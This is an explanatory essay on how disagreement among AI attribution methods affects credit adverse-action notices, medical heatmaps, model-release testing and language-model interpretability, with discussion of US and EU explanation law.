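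In a photograph that the network classified as a castle, the ordinary heatmap gave positive scores to both the castle and a lamppost. At the 5th percentile, the castle's score stayed positive but the lamppost's turned negative. A viewer could conclude that the lamppost's contribution was uncertain.

Bykov and colleagues tested the heatmaps on 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 photographs by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with random values. The network's output fell faster when they chose pixels from the 5th-percentile heatmap than from the ordinary one, especially for the first 12% of pixels. This suggests that pixels with consistently positive scores matter more to the network. The researchers also showed examples, including a slide of lung tissue, but did not test whether the heatmaps helped people make decisions.

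Their display shows uncertainty about one network's weights under one attribution method, not disagreement between methods. A builder could show the range across several methods in the same way, but a range that crosses zero could mean either that the feature hardly matters, as with account age, or that the methods conflict, as with debt ratio. A noise threshold would reduce this ambiguity.

A consistent score also doesn't mean the model has a good reason for its prediction. In another of their examples, a network recognised a horse partly from a watermark in the corner of the photograph, and the watermark's score stayed positive throughout the range. Labelling the watermark "robust" would be correct, but people tend to treat agreement as confirmation and might take the label as support for the network's reasoning.

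People can also misunderstand what is uncertain. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that shows how combinations of features affect a prediction and marks how uncertain those effects are. The participants in its user study all had a lot of experience with machine learning. They came to understand the marks, but some were confused at first, and one thought the marks showed uncertainty about the model's prediction. A loan officer would probably need plainer wording than "conflicting", such as "The explanation methods disagree about whether debt counted for or against this applicant."

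## What different decisions require: credit, medicine and model release

How much detail a display should give about disagreement depends on what its reader can do next. A lender has to turn the scores into a short list of reasons for the applicant. A doctor may have only minutes to decide about a patient. An engineer deciding whether to release a model can rerun it as often as she likes, so she can test a disputed score instead of choosing which method to believe.

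### The reasons an American lender must give

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the specific principal reasons or how to obtain them. Under the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

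Five columns of scores would not meet this duty, because they don't identify the principal reasons. In the loan example, a consensus display would leave out debt ratio, which might be a principal reason. A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and debt ratio under methods 1, 2 and 4, but missed payments and loan size under methods 3 and 5. The lender can't avoid this disagreement by omitting the direction of debt ratio's effect, because debt ratio is a reason for the denial only if it counted against the applicant.

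The law therefore pushes lenders towards using a single method, but doesn't specify which one. The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable methods for credit scoring systems. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed, and the other with the average for all applicants. An invented scorecard shows that the two methods can give different reasons.

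| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 | 30 | 28 |
| Debt ratio | 15 | 25 | 14 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 16 | 24 |

This applicant falls furthest short of applicants who just passed on missed payments (20 points) and debt ratio (10). She falls furthest short of the average applicant on missed payments (18) and length of credit history (12), and does slightly better than average on debt. A notice based on either comparison would comply.

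In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it kept them from meeting their duty to give specific and accurate reasons. It added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation.

The CFPB withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) calls the withdrawals "not necessarily final", but the agency does not intend to prioritise enforcing the guidance in the meantime. A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 also removed from Regulation B the theory that a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its effects (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows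 Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, neither change affected lenders' duty to give reasons. As of late 2026, lenders must still give accurate reasons, but the CFPB has withdrawn its statement that they must be able to validate the method that produces those reasons.

Bank supervisors have not filled the gap. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. It sets no enforceable standards. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's position that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but that its opacity can make outcomes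 harder to explain.

### Reasons that depend on how a method divides credit

Even a lender that has chosen Shapley values can send an applicant a notice explaining its credit decision that omits the factor the applicant most needs to know about. In *Navigating Disagreement*, Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. The procedure groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the notice lists those with the largest shares.

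In Shanklin and colleagues' constructed example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4 only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
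| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. If the applicant's log-odds were 3.5 above the lender's limit, she would still be refused after correcting either of those alone, but correcting her credit use would get her approved. If the credit bureau had misreported her credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a general solution either. If two factors can each trigger the same penalty, as the two records of missed payments can, both are assigned no effect, because correcting one leaves the other to trigger it. Shanklin and colleagues don't think the law settles how to treat joint effects, but they think it supports a reference profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender refused this applicant rather than approving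 her. The Wells Fargo researchers allow such a profile, but their own illustration uses a more favourable one.

A reference group near the threshold can also change when a lender recalibrates its model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares applicants with others in a passing band of fixed width in log-odds. Suppose recalibration doubles every gap in log-odds. If the reference applicants stayed the same, every factor's contribution would double and the reasons would keep their order. But the band would now cover only the lower half of its former range above the pass mark, so the reference applicants would change, and the reasons could change even though everyone's rank stayed the same.

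### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system, a category that includes systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require the organisation to rank the reasons or use a particular method.

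The date by which lenders must comply is less clear. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that an amending regulation moved the deadline for most listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties on those systems, so the delay may not cover it. But Article 86 applies only to systems on the high-risk list, and a lender could argue that the list has no force until the later date. In *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), European Parliament Research expects the Act to take full effect in 2028.

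The General Data Protection Regulation already requires lenders to explain automated decisions. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts the leading case, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data the assessment had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor an account of every computational step would be enough.

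The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A lender could work this out by testing the model on different data, without first deciding which attribution method was right.

### When the provider chooses the explanation

Lenders have their own interest in which reasons applicants see. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou describe this conflict of interest in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023). When several explanations of a decision are defensible, the organisation providing them can pick the one that suits it. The paper distinguishes this from tampering with the model or its data. Choosing among standard methods is harder to detect, because every score the provider reports may be correct.

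Suppose a model adds 1 to its output for an applicant's postcode and .4 for missed payments. Four other features carry exactly the same information as the postcode, but the model ignores them. With the interventional value function, SHAP gives postcode a score of 1. With the conditional one, it divides that score equally among the five features, so postcode gets .2 and falls below missed payments. A lender that didn't want to discuss postcodes could choose the conditional version.

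The American rule limits this choice, because a lender that lists a feature the model ignores would find it hard to argue that the feature was "actually scored". The limit is weaker if the model gives all five features a little weight. A lender can also split one factor into several small ones, each too minor to appear in the notice.

This argument is about incentives and isn't evidence that lenders behave this way, but the possible effect is large. Suppose postcode ranks as a principal reason under each of five methods for 60% of refused applicants, independently across methods. A lender that could pick a method for each applicant would have to disclose postcode only when it ranked as a principal reason under all five, which would happen in 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of cases. The results of real methods are correlated, so the drop from 60% would be smaller.

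Fixing the method in advance would keep the figure at 60%. The lender would also have to commit to the baseline, the value function and the grouping of features, or it could still influence the result through those choices. Even then, it could first run all five methods on last year's applications and commit to the one whose explanations included postcode least often. A regulator could prevent that by setting the reference group itself, but a rule that fixed every detail would be slow to change if the method turned out to be faulty.

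An auditor could catch what advance commitment misses. The lender would run several methods and give the auditor all the results and access to the model. If most methods ranked postcode highly but the notices rarely mentioned it, the auditor could change the postcodes in a sample of applications and count how many decisions changed. The auditor needs access to the model because a lender can build a discriminatory model that looks harmless under several attribution methods.

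NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports similar demands from the American campaign group Better Markets, which wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every refusal that involves AI.

Audits and advance commitment seem to work best together, because the commitment gives the auditor something definite to check. But an individual applicant would not learn from either that her own notice was misleading. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require a bank to show a customer all the data that AI used to refuse her a loan and to give her a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The applicant whose use of credit was misreported could then find the mistake, whichever reasons her notice listed.

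### Doctors with little time

A doctor can act on an explanation in ways an applicant can't, such as looking again at part of an X-ray or ordering another test. But she first has to notice that something is wrong, and heatmaps don't seem to help much with that.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 American clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from either an ordinary model or a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, tend to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some predictions came with a heatmap.

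| Clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model and heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model and heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps could have revealed the bias, because they highlighted areas that had no bearing on the diagnosis. They recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, and the plausible range for that gain runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so there may have been no gain. The clinicians worked online without the interruptions of a ward, and doctors on duty would probably find it even harder to study a heatmap. The experiment did not include conflicting heatmaps, but if one misleading heatmap didn't alert most clinicians, a second one that disagreed with it might not either.

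Feature scores may suit doctors no better. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites research in which clinicians often found that Shapley-based explanations did not match how they reason about patients. It also cites a comparison in which all seven heatmap methods tested were significantly worse than radiologists at locating the relevant findings on chest X-rays. The methods could have been at fault, or the models could have been relying on something other than what the radiologists marked.

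Elangovan and Ting tested how stable heatmaps are when a network changes. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, then compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, a later stage of training that adjusts more of the network. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table gives the average overlap between the areas highlighted before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means identical.

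| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | .777 | .643 |
| DenseNet201 | .699 | .690 |
| ResNet50V2 | .519 | .383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both build heatmaps from a network's later layers, yet which network is most stable depends on the method used. The gap between the two methods was wider for some diseases, such as COVID-19, where InceptionV3's overlap was .720 under LayerCAM and .404 under Grad-CAM++.

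These figures compare each method with itself at two stages of training. DenseNet201's similar scores in the two columns therefore don't show that its two heatmaps highlight the same part of the lung, because each method could consistently highlight a different part. To find out whether the methods agree, a hospital would have to compare them on the same image and the same version of the network.

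Makers of medical devices have the same conflict of interest as lenders. A company could report InceptionV3's .777 to a regulator and leave out the .643. Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the attribution method, and want companies to check claims about explanations with several methods. Naming the method takes little effort, and the regulator would know which one to rerun, but a company could still name only the method that gave the best result.

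Showing the doctor one tested heatmap, or none, seems better than showing several. Comparing methods takes time and technical access that the hospital's engineers have before deployment but the doctor doesn't have at the bedside. A warning that the methods conflict would help only if it came with a step the doctor could take, such as asking a second radiologist to read the image.

### Engineers can test a disputed score

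When two methods disagree about a feature, an engineer can change the feature and rerun the model to see whether the output changes. She can also remove the feature from the training data and retrain the model. The two tests measure different things. If the model uses x₁ and ignores its exact copy x₂, changing x₁ alone can change the output, but a model retrained without x₁ can use x₂ instead.

| Test | Result | What the engineer learns |
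|---|---|---|
| Change x₁ only | Output changes | This model uses x₁ |
| Change x₂ only | Output stays the same | This model does not use x₂ |
| Retrain without x₁ | New model uses x₂ and is just as accurate | An accurate model doesn't need x₁ |

If x₁ were postcode, the engineer would learn from the first test that the model has a problem. From the retraining test, she would learn that removing postcode doesn't reduce accuracy but also doesn't solve the problem, because the new model gets the same information from x₂. If she ran only the retraining test, she might conclude that the original model had never relied on postcode.

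Researchers also judge attribution methods by retraining models. In the ROAR benchmark, they remove the features that a method ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. Elangovan and Ting report that many popular methods did no better on this benchmark than random rankings. Redundant features can explain part of such a result, because the original model may have relied heavily on a feature that the retrained model does well without.

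Changing inputs also avoids the question of how to divide a joint effect. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, correcting either credit history or use of credit lowers the log-odds by 4, and so does correcting both. The engineer can report all three results without giving each factor a share. With the two records of missed payments, the model's output stays the same when only one is changed but moves when both are. A model with 14 factors has 91 pairs, which a computer can usually test in seconds.

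To decide on a release, the engineer needs to know how often a problem occurs, not only whether it occurs for one applicant. She could change the postcode in 1,000 applications, though she should check that the changed applications are realistic. If 30 decisions were reversed, she would estimate a rate of 3%, give or take about one percentage point, and could compare that with the lender's limit. Conflicting attributions mainly help her choose what to test first.

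A refused applicant can do none of this. She has no access to the model and only one application. Paying off debts to find out whether they mattered would take months and change other parts of her record, and by then the lender may be using a newer model. But the lender could run the test for her in a moment, and would have to in order to give the kind of explanation that the EU's Court of Justice suggested.

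### Language models

Engineers who work on language models face the same disagreements when they attribute a model's output to words in the prompt, parts of the network, or examples in the training data. Testing a disputed attribution takes far more effort for some of these than for others.

Prompts are the easiest to test. If two methods disagree about whether one sentence made a model refuse a request, the engineer can delete the sentence and rerun the prompt. She needs to run both versions repeatedly, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If the model refused in 12 of 20 runs with the sentence and 3 of 20 without it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Deleting a sentence can also leave a strange prompt, so she can also try replacing it with a neutral one.

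To test an internal component, the engineer can replace its activity with its activity on a different prompt and see whether the answer changes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use such interventions in *MIB*, a benchmark of methods for finding which parts of a language model carry out a task. Attribution methods were among the best at this, along with methods that learn which connections to keep. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for breaking a network's activity into interpretable features, but on a related task, finding where a model represents a particular variable, their features did no better than single neurons. An engineer can therefore use attributions to narrow the search, but needs interventions to confirm the results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports another reason to check, which is that SHAP scores for internal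 features gave almost no information about the direction of the features' effects.

Attributions to training examples are the hardest to check. The direct test of whether a document caused a behaviour is to remove it and train the model again, which takes far too much compute for a large model. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead compares attribution methods by how well they select useful training data, filter out toxic or biased examples, and trace a fact to its source. No method was best on all three tasks, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive. An engineer who wants to remove the source of a harmful behaviour can fine-tune a smaller model with and without the examples that each method flags. The larger model may not respond the same way, so she would also have to test it directly before releasing it.
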